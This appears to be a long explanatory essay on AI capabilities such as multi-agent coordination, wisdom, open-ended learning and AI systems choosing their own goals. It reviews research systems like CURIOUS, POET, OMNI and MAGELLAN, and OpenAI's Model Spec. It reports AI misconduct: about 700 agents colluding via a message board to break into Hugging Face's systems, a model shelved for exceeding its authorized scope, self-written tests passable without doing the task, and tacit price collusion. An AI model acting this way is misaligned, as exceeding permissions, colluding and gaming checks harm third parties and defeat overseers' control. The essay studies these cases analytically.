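Copies of one model should have some advantages over human colleagues, because they can pass on their complete working notes and all pursue the same goal. But Imas and colleagues cite a study in which adding agents made performance 39 to 70 per cent worse on tasks that required planning a sequence of steps. They also cite OpenAI's Noam Brown, who credits coordination between agents with less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs. When developers train many agents together, the agents often end up working separately.

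### Cooperation with outsiders

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They set up a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents had false beliefs about how the test was graded and didn't simply do their tasks. But a joint attack by 700 agents also takes impressive coordination, so agents can evidently work together in ways that harm everyone else.

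In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) discuss cooperation in a wider sense, as the process by which a whole society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. They call the usual approach to AI solipsistic, after the view that only one's own mind exists, because developers train a system on a world that doesn't react to it, assume that this world will stay the same after release, and treat other agents as objects to predict.

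In one hypothetical example, three booking systems in San Francisco make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. Each system does its job perfectly, but hundreds of people can't get a table while "fully booked" restaurants have empty ones.

A solipsistic superintelligence could solve any task in a world that didn't change, and could predict everything except how others would respond to its release. Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons why more predictive power wouldn't solve this problem. Nobody has data on a situation that has never existed, people change their behaviour when they learn that a system is predicting it, and there are too many combinations of possible responses. People also accept arrangements partly because they can contest them, so even a system that could predict every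 combination would lack legitimacy if it imposed an outcome.

They therefore argue that cooperation is a property of the whole group, not an ability that developers can scale up like reasoning or coding. Similarly, no driver, however skilled, can decide alone which side of the road everyone will use.

Part of this conclusion follows from their definition, which rules out foresight about reactions to the system itself, but real developers can retrain a model after seeing how people respond to it. The evidence from markets is more convincing. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly. Those programs cooperated at the customers' expense, so making agents better at cooperating could worsen this problem.

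Trivedi and colleagues want to detect such outcomes with tests in which the other participants adapt. In a bargaining test with fixed opponents, a system can find a weakness and exploit it indefinitely. If the opponents learn, this stops working, and the score depends on the arrangement all the participants reach. Simulated worlds with many agents already exist, but Trivedi and colleagues say that no current method meets all their requirements, which include opponents that adapt strategically and scores that researchers can compare between runs.

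They describe research on cooperation as peripheral to the main effort of training ever larger single models. They give no figures for staff or spending, but the incentives make the claim plausible. A company that sells agents profits directly when copies of its own model work well together, but if its agents reach fair arrangements with everyone else's, most of the benefit goes to other people.

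### Wisdom and philosophical judgement

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, such as those where the values at stake have no common scale or nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about cause and effect, but these often conflict, and choosing between them takes metacognition. A heart specialist might follow "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts". A wise one consults a much more junior colleague if she realizes that the colleague knows the patient's history better.

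Wisdom is hard to test because the reasoning matters as well as the answer, and a wise answer depends on the details of the situation. Johnson and colleagues suggest adapting tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. A model would read about a social dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and human raters would score its reflections against criteria chosen in advance. Other models could do the scoring if their scores agreed with the humans'. The dilemmas would have to be new to the model, and some should concern the AI itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request.

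Training requires much more feedback than testing does. A computer can run a program thousands of times a day and report every failure. It may take ten years to learn whether advice to sell a family business was good, and nobody will ever see what would have happened if the family had kept it. Human raters can respond sooner, but Johnson and colleagues warn that raters may like an answer for the wrong reasons.

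One of their proposals is to train a model first to recognize when a situation calls for, say, humility, and then to act accordingly. Another is to reward good explanations as well as good answers. But they point out that models can invent false explanations of their own outputs, so rewarding explanations might only teach a model to sound wise.

Johnson and colleagues hope that wise AI would also be cooperative, since people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. This correlation among humans, like the correlations behind *g*, may not carry over to machines. A system that knew its own limits well could use that knowledge to deceive people more effectively.

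Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues more broadly in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find hard. These might include which beings can suffer and how much future generations count. He considers the possibility that people solve all the important problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI. That seems unlikely to happen soon, since many of these problems remain unsolved after more than two thousand years of philosophy. A great deal may therefore depend on how well AI can do philosophy.

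Forethought's interview with him covers whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. It also covers whether people need to solve metaphilosophy, the question of how to solve philosophical problems, before they can trust AI's answers to crucial questions about the future.

Feedback is even scarcer in philosophy than in practical advice, because experts disagree and no later event settles who was right. If graders reward the conclusions they already hold, a model will learn their opinions. Researchers could test part of the ability by training a model only on text written before specialists discovered the flaws in certain arguments, then asking it to find those flaws. A model that found them would be a good critic, though it might still be bad at finding true answers.

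It is hard to say how little work goes into improving AI's philosophical ability. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* shows that some people are working on it. Bradford Saad, a philosopher who commented on the winning essays, studies the risk that AI agents will cause catastrophes by making philosophical errors. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a summer programme that teaches philosophers the skills AI firms want. But a company may hire philosophers to advise on how its chatbot should behave without trying to make the chatbot better at philosophy.

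Metaphilosophy may also lack researchers for reasons unrelated to money. A commenter on the forum post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* calls the concept "hopelessly broad" because thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it.

### What customers pay for and graders can check

The commercial explanation for these differences is that developers train the abilities customers will pay for and graders can check. Programming meets both conditions, while philosophy meets neither. Developers spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which fits this explanation.

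Commercial demand explains the work on mathematics less well, since few customers buy theorems. Yet Genewein and colleagues list a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among AI's recent achievements, many written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Companies would pay well for coordination between agents, but progress has been slow, perhaps because it is hard to tell which agents deserve the credit when a large group succeeds. These two cases suggest that how easily results can be checked may matter more than commercial demand, though solving famous problems also brings good publicity.

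People often reply that general progress will improve neglected abilities too. In the simple model of training used earlier, a unit of effort adds one point to the chosen ability and *t* points to every other. If *t* is only 0.01 and developers spend 1,000 units on programming and one on wisdom, wisdom rises by 11 points, 10 of them from the work on programming. So even slight transfer could improve a neglected ability more than all the direct work on it.

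But programming would rise by 1,000 points, so wisdom would fall 989 points further behind, and Wei Dai was asked about that kind of lag. Direct work on wisdom would also still be worthwhile, because one more unit of it would raise wisdom by one point, a hundred times as much as one more unit of work on programming would.

The early language models and the strong correlations between benchmarks support the reply, but long-term memory is evidence against it. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 overall on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, but no higher on storing memories. Storing memories may require changing how the system works, which more training of the same kind wouldn't do.

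The correlations also come mostly from abilities that already have good tests, so they reveal little about metacognition, attention or social cognition. Researchers could learn more by giving the new tests to several generations of models at once. If scores rose steadily on an ability that nobody had trained directly, general progress would be the likely cause. The comparison would work best soon after a test came out, because developers can start training for it once people notice the scores.

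## What would it be for an AI system to choose its own goals?

Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties puts goal-setting under executive functions, next to planning and restraint. This treats choosing goals as another ability that systems can have to different degrees. But people use "choosing its own goals" to mean at least four different things, and not all of them are abilities.

### Four kinds of choice

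Suppose a battery company asks an AI research agent to find out why its batteries lose capacity in the cold. The agent decides to test the liquid inside the battery before it tests the metal contacts. It has chosen a subgoal, which it pursues only to finish the task. Any agent doing a long job has to make such choices all the time.

The company lets the agent train between projects. The agent chooses to practise simulating battery chemistry, because it is improving quickly at that and is already excellent at statistics.

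Later the agent reports that the cold-weather problem is hardly worth solving, because few of the company's customers live in cold places. It proposes looking for a cheaper material instead. Now it is choosing which problems are worth solving, though it still judges them by what the company wants.

Finally, the agent might start trying to protect rivers from mining waste, even when this harms the company. This would be a change in its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake.

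We can't always tell these choices apart by looking at what an agent proposes. An agent might recommend a material that needs no mining because customers will pay more for it, or because the agent cares about rivers. We would have to see what it did when the two aims conflicted.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant system could devote itself to calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent.

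The thesis is easiest to accept if intelligence means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, as it does for Legg and Hutter and for Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Wanting only the digits of pi then can't count against a system's intelligence. But that definition assumes part of the answer, and some people think that reflecting on one's goals is part of being intelligent.

Their best evidence is human behaviour. Evolution gave people strong desires for food, sex and survival, yet some become celibate or die for a cause. Reflection also seems necessary for vague tasks. Someone asked to end world hunger has to consider the purpose of the request before making a plan. An AI that couldn't do this would be worse than a person at some of the most important problems.

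Most of this is compatible with orthogonality. Working out what "end world hunger" should mean is a way of serving the people who asked. Ascetics may have come to find satisfaction in self-denial. An agent can also be better or worse at noticing that a goal rests on a factual mistake, or that two goals conflict. But when two final goals conflict, the agent still has to decide which should give way. If it consults some further goal, that goal was the more basic one. If it has no further goal, it is hard to see how a test could mark its decision right or wrong.

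If moral realists are right that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants, then discovering them would be an ability, and a more intelligent agent might be better at it. An agent could still discover that cruelty is wrong and not care, unless a sincere moral judgement must motivate whoever makes it. Philosophers disagree about whether it must, and the orthogonality thesis is in doubt only if it must.

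### Having a goal at all

An agent can't choose or revise its goals unless it has some, and doing a job well doesn't prove that it has any. Ants maintain complex societies because evolution selected the instincts for it, though presumably no ant has that aim. Likewise, a program could trade shares very profitably without understanding what profit is. Asking whether a system acts as if it were maximizing something doesn't help either, because practically any behaviour maximizes some quantity.

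One account in AI safety research lists six traits that make a system goal-directed. Such a system understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers many possible plans, including long ones, and compares them by their outcomes. It takes account of effects distant in space or time. Its parts all work towards the plan it judges best, and it changes the plan when circumstances change. A calculator has none of these traits, while a satellite navigator that steers drivers around traffic jams compares outcomes to a limited extent.

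All six come in degrees, so a system can be more goal-directed in some respects than in others, just as it can be better at some tasks than at others. The battery company's agent might make long, flexible plans but be indifferent to anything that happens after the project ends. It would then have little reason to seize power, however intelligent it was.

These traits may not appear automatically as systems become more intelligent. A model trained only to answer questions could learn a lot of science without acquiring most of them. Training on long tasks in complex environments rewards them more directly, and companies have a commercial reason to train this way, because an agent is more useful if it can work out for itself how to achieve a broad objective.

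An agent's final goals can also change without any choice on its part. If developers reward an agent for gathering resources in a small simulation, it may come to want as many resources as possible, and keep wanting them after its release. Nobody would have intended that goal, and the agent wouldn't have chosen it, just as people don't choose to like sugar.

### Which choices can be scored

| What the agent chooses | Example | How to score the choice | What the score leaves open |
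|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | Testing the liquid first | Success at the task, and the cost | Which means the agent may use |
| What to practise | Simulating battery chemistry | Later improvement on tests | Which skills to test |
| Problems to solve | Finding a cheaper material | Results or expert judgement, relative to someone's purposes | Whose purposes to serve |
| Final goals | Protecting rivers | Only the facts and consistency of the reasoning | Which final goals it should have |

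Choosing subgoals and what to practise are abilities in the ordinary sense, because better choices lead to better results. Choosing problems is also an ability, once somebody has specified the purpose of solving them. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers measured a small part of this ability. The full ability is much harder to score because feedback is slow and incomplete, as it is for practical advice.

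Final goals are mostly a matter of disposition. Agents can differ in which final goals they have and how readily they change them, but an agent that changes them more often isn't thereby better at anything. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has a reason to keep its final goals, since it would do less to achieve them in the future if it had different ones. An agent could therefore be extremely intelligent and never revise its final goals.

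Permission is also a separate matter, and it affects even the choice of subgoals. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to break in but weren't permitted to. Morris and colleagues similarly rate autonomy separately from capability.

### How an agent chooses what to practise

For decades, researchers have studied how a machine could choose its own goals, partly to understand how children learn. A baby can try to grasp a toy without a teacher setting that goal. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey attempts to build machines that learn this way. They call these machines autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

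In their framework, a goal consists of a description the agent can use and a function that measures progress towards it. The agent looks at its situation, selects a goal, acts for a while, and stores what happened. It then scores its own attempt and adjusts its behaviour to do better next time. It may also change how it describes, scores and selects goals before starting again.

An agent can also learn from failed attempts. If it tries to put a cube on the left of a table and drops it on the right, it can replace the original goal in the stored attempt with the result it got, and learn from the attempt as if it had succeeded at putting the cube on the right.

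The hardest part is selecting goals, because most possible goals are too easy, too hard or impossible. One method favours goals of intermediate difficulty, at which the agent succeeds about half the time. But an agent that uses it may keep guessing coin tosses forever, because it guesses right about half the time. Colas and colleagues describe a better method, which favours goals with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate is changing.

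*CURIOUS* (2018) gives simple formulas for this. The agent sorts its goals into *N* kinds and regularly tests itself on each kind. Its learning progress *LP* is its success rate over the latest block of tests minus its success rate over the block before. It then picks kind *i* with probability

*pᵢ* = *ε*/*N* + (1 − *ε*) × |*LPᵢ*| / (|*LP*₁| + … + |*LP_N*|)

where *ε* is the share of choices it makes at random. Suppose that the battery company's agent has five kinds of exercise, tests itself in blocks of ten, and sets *ε* to 0.2.

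| Exercise | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate | Learning progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing graphs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4% |
| Simulating battery chemistry | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 57% |
| Finding faulty sensors | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 31% |
| Guessing coin tosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4% |
| Designing a new battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |

The agent mostly practises simulation, where it is improving. It also returns to finding faulty sensors when it starts to forget how, because the formula counts any change in skill, including a decline, as a reason to practise. Because some of its choices are random, it still tries to design a battery now and then, and it will notice if that ever becomes possible.

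Real data would be noisier than this example. In blocks of ten guesses, luck alone would typically move the coin-tossing score by about 0.2, as much as the drop in finding sensors. Longer blocks would reduce this error, but the agent would take longer to notice real changes.

*CURIOUS* tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two cubes. The arm learned to reach a target, then push a cube, then pick one up and place it, and finally stack one on the other, though nobody had specified that order. The researchers later shifted the arm's perception of one cube, which ruined its ability to push that cube. An arm that chose what to practise based on learning progress recovered 95 per cent of its earlier performance after 43,000 attempts, while one that chose at random took 78,000.

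Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers have supplied the list of goals and the rule for scoring them. More advanced agents learn some of what engineers would otherwise supply. One called IMAGINE recombines words from the goals it knows to describe new ones. But even IMAGINE doesn't choose its final goals in the sense discussed above, because engineers made it seek out new things to do and it has no way of deciding that something else matters more.

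### Inventing new challenges

An agent that only chooses from a fixed list of goals will eventually run out of things to learn. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that produces new challenges as well as solutions to them. The challenges are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker.

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. When the walker does well enough, the program creates new courses by randomly changing the first one. It discards any that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest. Each course it keeps gets its own walker, which trains on it. From time to time, the program also tries every walker on the other courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

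These transfers matter because nobody can predict which skill will be useful where. A walker stuck with a clumsy gait on one course may never improve by practising there, while a walker from a different course already has a better one.

To find out how hard the resulting courses were, the researchers trained new walkers directly on three that POET had solved, using the same learning method. A successful run scores at least 230. The best of five new walkers scored 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. They had typically learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because a fall loses them 100 points. Training on a series of gradually harder courses worked better, but still fell well short of POET's more difficult courses.

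This comparison favours POET, because the researchers chose only courses that POET had already solved. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to any course chosen in advance. The result therefore shows that inventing problems can lead to skills that direct practice misses, but not that it is the best way to solve a particular problem.

POET also varies only a few features of the ground. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that it will stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says the original system still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

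### Asking a language model what is interesting

Another weakness of learning progress is that an agent can keep progressing forever on trivial variations, such as arranging the same cutlery in slightly different ways. Researchers have tried to write formulas for novelty or interest, but agents tend to find ways to score well without doing anything interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tried asking a language model what is interesting instead, because such models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or boring.

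They tested the idea in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring ones, which repeated the interesting tasks a given number of times. They added 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. They used GPT-3 to classify tasks as interesting or boring, given what the agent could already do, and made those classified as boring a thousand times less likely to be selected. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

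| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of the 105 possible ones | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The agent that GPT-3 guided learned more of the boring tasks too, presumably because skills from the interesting tasks carried over. It did almost as well as an agent guided by the researchers' own list of what was interesting. This shows that GPT-3 could recognize repetition, but it is much weaker evidence that a language model can recognize a worthwhile problem, since the researchers had decided in advance what counted as interesting and the distinction was easy.

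In a second experiment, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself for an agent in a simulated kitchen. It read lists of what the agent could and couldn't do, suggested what to learn next, and wrote the conditions for checking success. The agent learned more tasks this way than it did from randomly generated tasks.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how such a system can go wrong. The agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but couldn't yet pick up the apple. GPT-4 first suggested slicing the potato with the knife. This may not have been too hard, because slicing is a single action in the simulation. But the conditions GPT-4 wrote required only that the potato come into view, then the knife, and that the potato then be sliced. They didn't check whether the agent had used the knife. An agent that writes its own tests can therefore pass them without doing what it set out to do, and in a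 kitchen with thousands of tasks nobody would read every test.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) goes further by having language models write the code for new environments as well as tasks. It adds a second check, in which a model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and decides whether it is interestingly different, much as a researcher searches the literature to see whether someone has already had the same idea. The reasoning is that models are often better at judging ideas than at producing them.

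*Voyager* (2023) uses a language model to propose tasks, one at a time, for an agent in Minecraft, based on the agent's surroundings, health, possessions, and past successes and failures. Hughes and colleagues describe how the agent saves verified skills in a library and reuses them for harder tasks, without retraining the model. They count unlocking Minecraft's technology tree, in which simple tools make better ones possible, among Voyager's achievements.

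The instructions for *Voyager*, a Minecraft agent, give it an ultimate goal, which includes making as many diverse discoveries as possible and becoming "the best Minecraft player in the world". The model chooses the steps towards that goal and what to practise on the way. To some extent it also judges which tasks are worth doing, but the game's designers had already filled the game with things worth making.

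### An agent that predicts its own progress

Measuring learning progress takes many attempts at each goal, which becomes impractical with thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) train a language-model agent to predict its progress instead. One copy of the model acts, and a second estimates the chance that the first will succeed at a given goal. The program uses the difference between this estimate and one from an earlier version of the second copy as the measure of learning progress.

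The model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, so practice growing one plant also changes its estimates for other plants. If it had to track 25,000 goals separately over 500,000 attempts, it would average only 20 attempts at each.

Those numbers come from the main experiment, which takes place in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. About 80 per cent of the goals are impossible, because the scene lacks something the agent needs. Only 0.1 per cent, or about 25 goals, involve growing a carnivore.

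*MAGELLAN* was the only method to reach a success rate of 90 per cent in every category without help from the researchers. Another method learned faster, but the researchers had sorted the goals into groups for it, with all the impossible ones in a single group, which made them easy to avoid.

Gaven and colleagues also tested the agent's estimates on goals it had never practised. The estimates were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and so predicted failure on any new one. For carnivores, which the agent hadn't fully mastered, the error was 30 points. This is a useful way to measure one part of metacognition, which has few good tests.

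The agent's language model had only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against applying the results to open-ended learning in the real world. The experiment also provides little evidence about choosing problems, because the researchers wrote all 25,000 goals and scored the agent on how many it mastered, not on whether a goal such as growing a lion was worth pursuing.

### Does superintelligence require open-endedness?

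Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended. Roughly, an open-ended system keeps producing artifacts, such as designs, proofs or strategies, that are both new and possible to learn from. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer.

To make this precise, let *L*(*t*, *T*) be an observer's expected error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

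- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with *L*(*t*, *T′*) > *L*(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: for every *T*, and every *t* and *t′* with *t* < *t′* < *T*, *L*(*t′*, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*).

An open-ended system always has something less predictable to come, and seeing more of its past always makes its future easier to predict. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because a viewer who has learned that it is static has nothing more to learn. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien expert who finds them all predictable.

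Hughes and colleagues argue that people and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpassed them would have to be capable of it too. They doubt that training on a fixed collection of text could produce this capacity, partly because people rarely write down the whole process behind a discovery. They think a system will have to form hypotheses, test them, and choose what to learn from next.

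Even a very simple program can satisfy the formal definition. For example, a program could start at zero and add or subtract 1 at each step according to a coin toss. The best prediction of any later number is the current one, and the expected squared error equals the number of steps ahead. Numbers further ahead are always harder to predict, and seeing more of the sequence always helps, so the program meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues could reply that the observer's measure of error determines what counts as interesting, and that nobody cares about these numbers. That is reasonable, but it means that the formula leaves out the judgement of what is interesting, which Zhang and colleagues had to get from a language model.

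The definition also raises a problem for the claim that every superintelligence must be open-ended. As Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, a system would no longer be open-ended for human observers if its discoveries became too advanced for people to learn from. It could still be a superintelligence. They consider such a system unsafe and not worth building, which is a good reason to want AI that stays open-ended for people but doesn't support the claim.

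Hughes and colleagues' doubts about fixed data are plausible but not conclusive. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't endlessly surprise an observer who has learned to predict that dataset, but no human could learn to predict the training data of a large language model. Fixed starting points can also have surprising consequences, as the axioms of arithmetic do. Hughes and colleagues allow that a model might recombine ideas in an open-ended way if something outside it checked the results. This would produce output like the mathematical manuscripts in Lean that Genewein and colleagues list.

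Open-endedness also has limits in practice. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. A program chose tasks for AdA according to how much the agent could learn from them. AdA kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off. Every finite system will presumably level off eventually, so it is more useful to ask how long that takes.

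Even if superintelligence does require open-endedness, it need not choose its own final goals. AlphaGo, one of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system, kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from, but its only goal was to win at Go. A superintelligence that was better than people at virtually everything would also have to be better at deciding what to practise and, given some purpose, which problems to work on, but people could still supply that purpose.

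## Do few laboratories pursue AI that chooses its own goals, and should more do so?

Doug Smith, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of mind, complains in *Minds Engineered Not to Mind* that the leading AI laboratories want to build systems that surpass people in every ability except deciding for themselves what is worth having. Minai (2025) similarly claims in *Bounded Alignment* that most work in AI is done on the assumption that its purpose is to give people tools for human goals.

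Neither author counts laboratories, and both are concerned mainly with final goals. Developers are more willing to let AI make other choices. They want agents to pick their own subgoals, some of their researchers study systems that choose what to practise, and OpenAI is trying to automate more and more of AI research.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In September 2025, as its models began to act in the world as well as chat, OpenAI added a section titled "No other objectives", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

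The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows a model to pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules have the most authority, followed by its other instructions, those of the developer who built the application, those of the user, and finally defaults that the context can override. The model's own messages have no authority, so an agent that wrote itself a new goal in its notes couldn't later treat the note as an order.

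OpenAI says a model must not adopt certain goals, including earning money for OpenAI, preserving itself, gathering computing power and enforcing morality. The model may consider these only as a means of following its instructions. The ban extends to good causes, so if a user describes a conflict with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must not contact the colleague on its own initiative.

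In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says its mission is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue even that goal autonomously. It argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would be deciding what is moral for everyone who used them. It adds that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong, but can't determine which trade-offs between values to make.

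An agent that asked about every subgoal would be nearly useless, so OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on a scope in advance. The scope sets out which subgoals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the model lists the reservations it will make, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit. The agent always needs explicit permission to hack, acquire resources, create further agents or modify itself.

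In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand what people intend and value so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the new text. A model comparing job offers may consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

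The new version also includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. However, Infobae reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle. It was previously a fixed rule, whereas a user can explicitly relax a user-level principle under the earlier definitions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. Models have more room to work out what people want, but OpenAI doesn't invite them to choose different goals.

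These documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. But an agent that exceeds its scope hasn't necessarily chosen a new final goal. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* presents the attack on Hugging Face as an example of models breaking rules while pursuing goals people assigned.

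Anthropic guides its Claude models with written principles that it calls a constitution. Smith describes two cases in which it has also paid some attention to what its models seem to prefer. In model welfare tests, Anthropic observed that the models had an aversion to abuse that nobody had written into their rules, and it then let them end conversations with persistently abusive users. It has also promised to interview each model before retiring it, but has not promised to act on the answers. In both cases, Smith points out, Anthropic decides which preferences count, so a model needs permission to act on any preferences it may have.

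### Choosing what to practise

The claim that few laboratories pursue AI that sets its own goals is much weaker when those goals are for practice. The Flowers team at Inria, a French research institute, produced *CURIOUS* and *MAGELLAN*, the systems described earlier that choose exercises by learning progress. Hughes and colleagues wrote their case for open-endedness at Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI developers, which also built AdA. Minai cites recent proposals for agents that define their own environments, goals and tasks.

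Nobody can turn such examples into a reliable count, partly because companies can use the same methods under other names. A program that gives a model problems of suitable difficulty can help train it in mathematics or code, whether or not anyone says that the system is choosing its goals. If a company had 1,000 researchers, of whom 20 described their work as open-ended learning and another 200 built such programs, the share working on goal selection would be 2 or 22 per cent, depending on the definition. Companies don't publish such figures, and nobody outside them knows how much computing power they use to choose training problems.

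A good reason to do more research on AI that chooses its own goals is that nobody can specify an unexpected discovery in advance. A company that asks an agent for a better battery liquid may never hear about a design that needs no liquid. In a small example of the same advantage, POET solved obstacle courses that direct training could not.

But developers already train their models on a huge variety of tasks, so they may get some of this benefit without letting a model choose any of them. The argument also supports only wider exploration, and an agent can explore widely while people decide which of its findings are worth having.

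### Choosing research problems

In September 2026 OpenAI said that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also found that high-level planning was a minimal part of its agents' output, but this is weaker evidence that people make these decisions, because plans are short. A one-page decision to try a new training method might lead to thousands of pages of code, so planning would be a tiny fraction of the text even if agents made every decision.

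However, OpenAI isn't neglecting this ability. It is trying to build an automated researcher, which would be of limited use if it couldn't tell promising questions from dull ones. Between January and August 2026, its staff's use of agents grew in every category of research activity. But OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision, and it says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. So people may keep choosing the problems even after AI can choose them well.

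### Can developers leave out the ability to judge goals?

Smith doubts that developers can raise every other ability and leave out the ability to choose goals. He accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, but he says laboratories need the stronger claim that the goals they assign will stay in place while a system becomes far more capable than people.

Smith's reason is that judging options and judging goals take the same ability. To carry out even a simple instruction, an agent has to break the task into parts, compare approaches against the goal, and decide when the work is done. It could use the same ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. Good professionals often do this. A doctor may tell a patient that he doesn't need the operation he came for, and a lawyer may advise a client that a lawsuit isn't worth winning. On his account, a developer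 who wants an equally useful AI that never questions its own goals has to build one that can evaluate everything else, then maintain that exception while improving the rest of its abilities.

Smith is probably right that developers can't remove the ability. But his examples don't involve a change of final goals. The doctor rejects the operation because she is still trying to make the patient healthy. An AI that judged its own final goal would also need a standard to judge it by, and if it used the standards its developers had taught it, it might well approve of the goal. It could also produce an excellent argument against the goal and continue to pursue it, just as a philosopher can explain why eating meat is wrong and still eat it. The danger is that training may give a system several standards that conflict in unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows in advance which one it will follow.

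Smith claims only that the separation may not last as systems improve, and he calls the laboratories' project a gamble. He worries about its success as well as its failure. Developers can train a model never to ask for anything for itself, and it would then say it was content whether or not it had interests that people ought to respect. Smith would prefer an AI that really thrived in its role, as a guide dog can. He isn't asking laboratories to give AI the authority to set its own goals, which he says would end the arrangement.

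### Does general intelligence require goals of its own?

Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks an agent can't have general intelligence unless it sets its own goals. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost all the situations it meets, including very new ones.

He divides the traits people want in AI into two groups. Safety traits include obedience, honesty and transparency. Performance traits include autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning, and the motivation to pursue goals the agent generates itself. He argues that even a robot waiter would need every performance trait. Without them it would make bad choices, fail to cope with surprises, and constantly ask for instructions. But the same traits would let it deceive, disobey and do harm.

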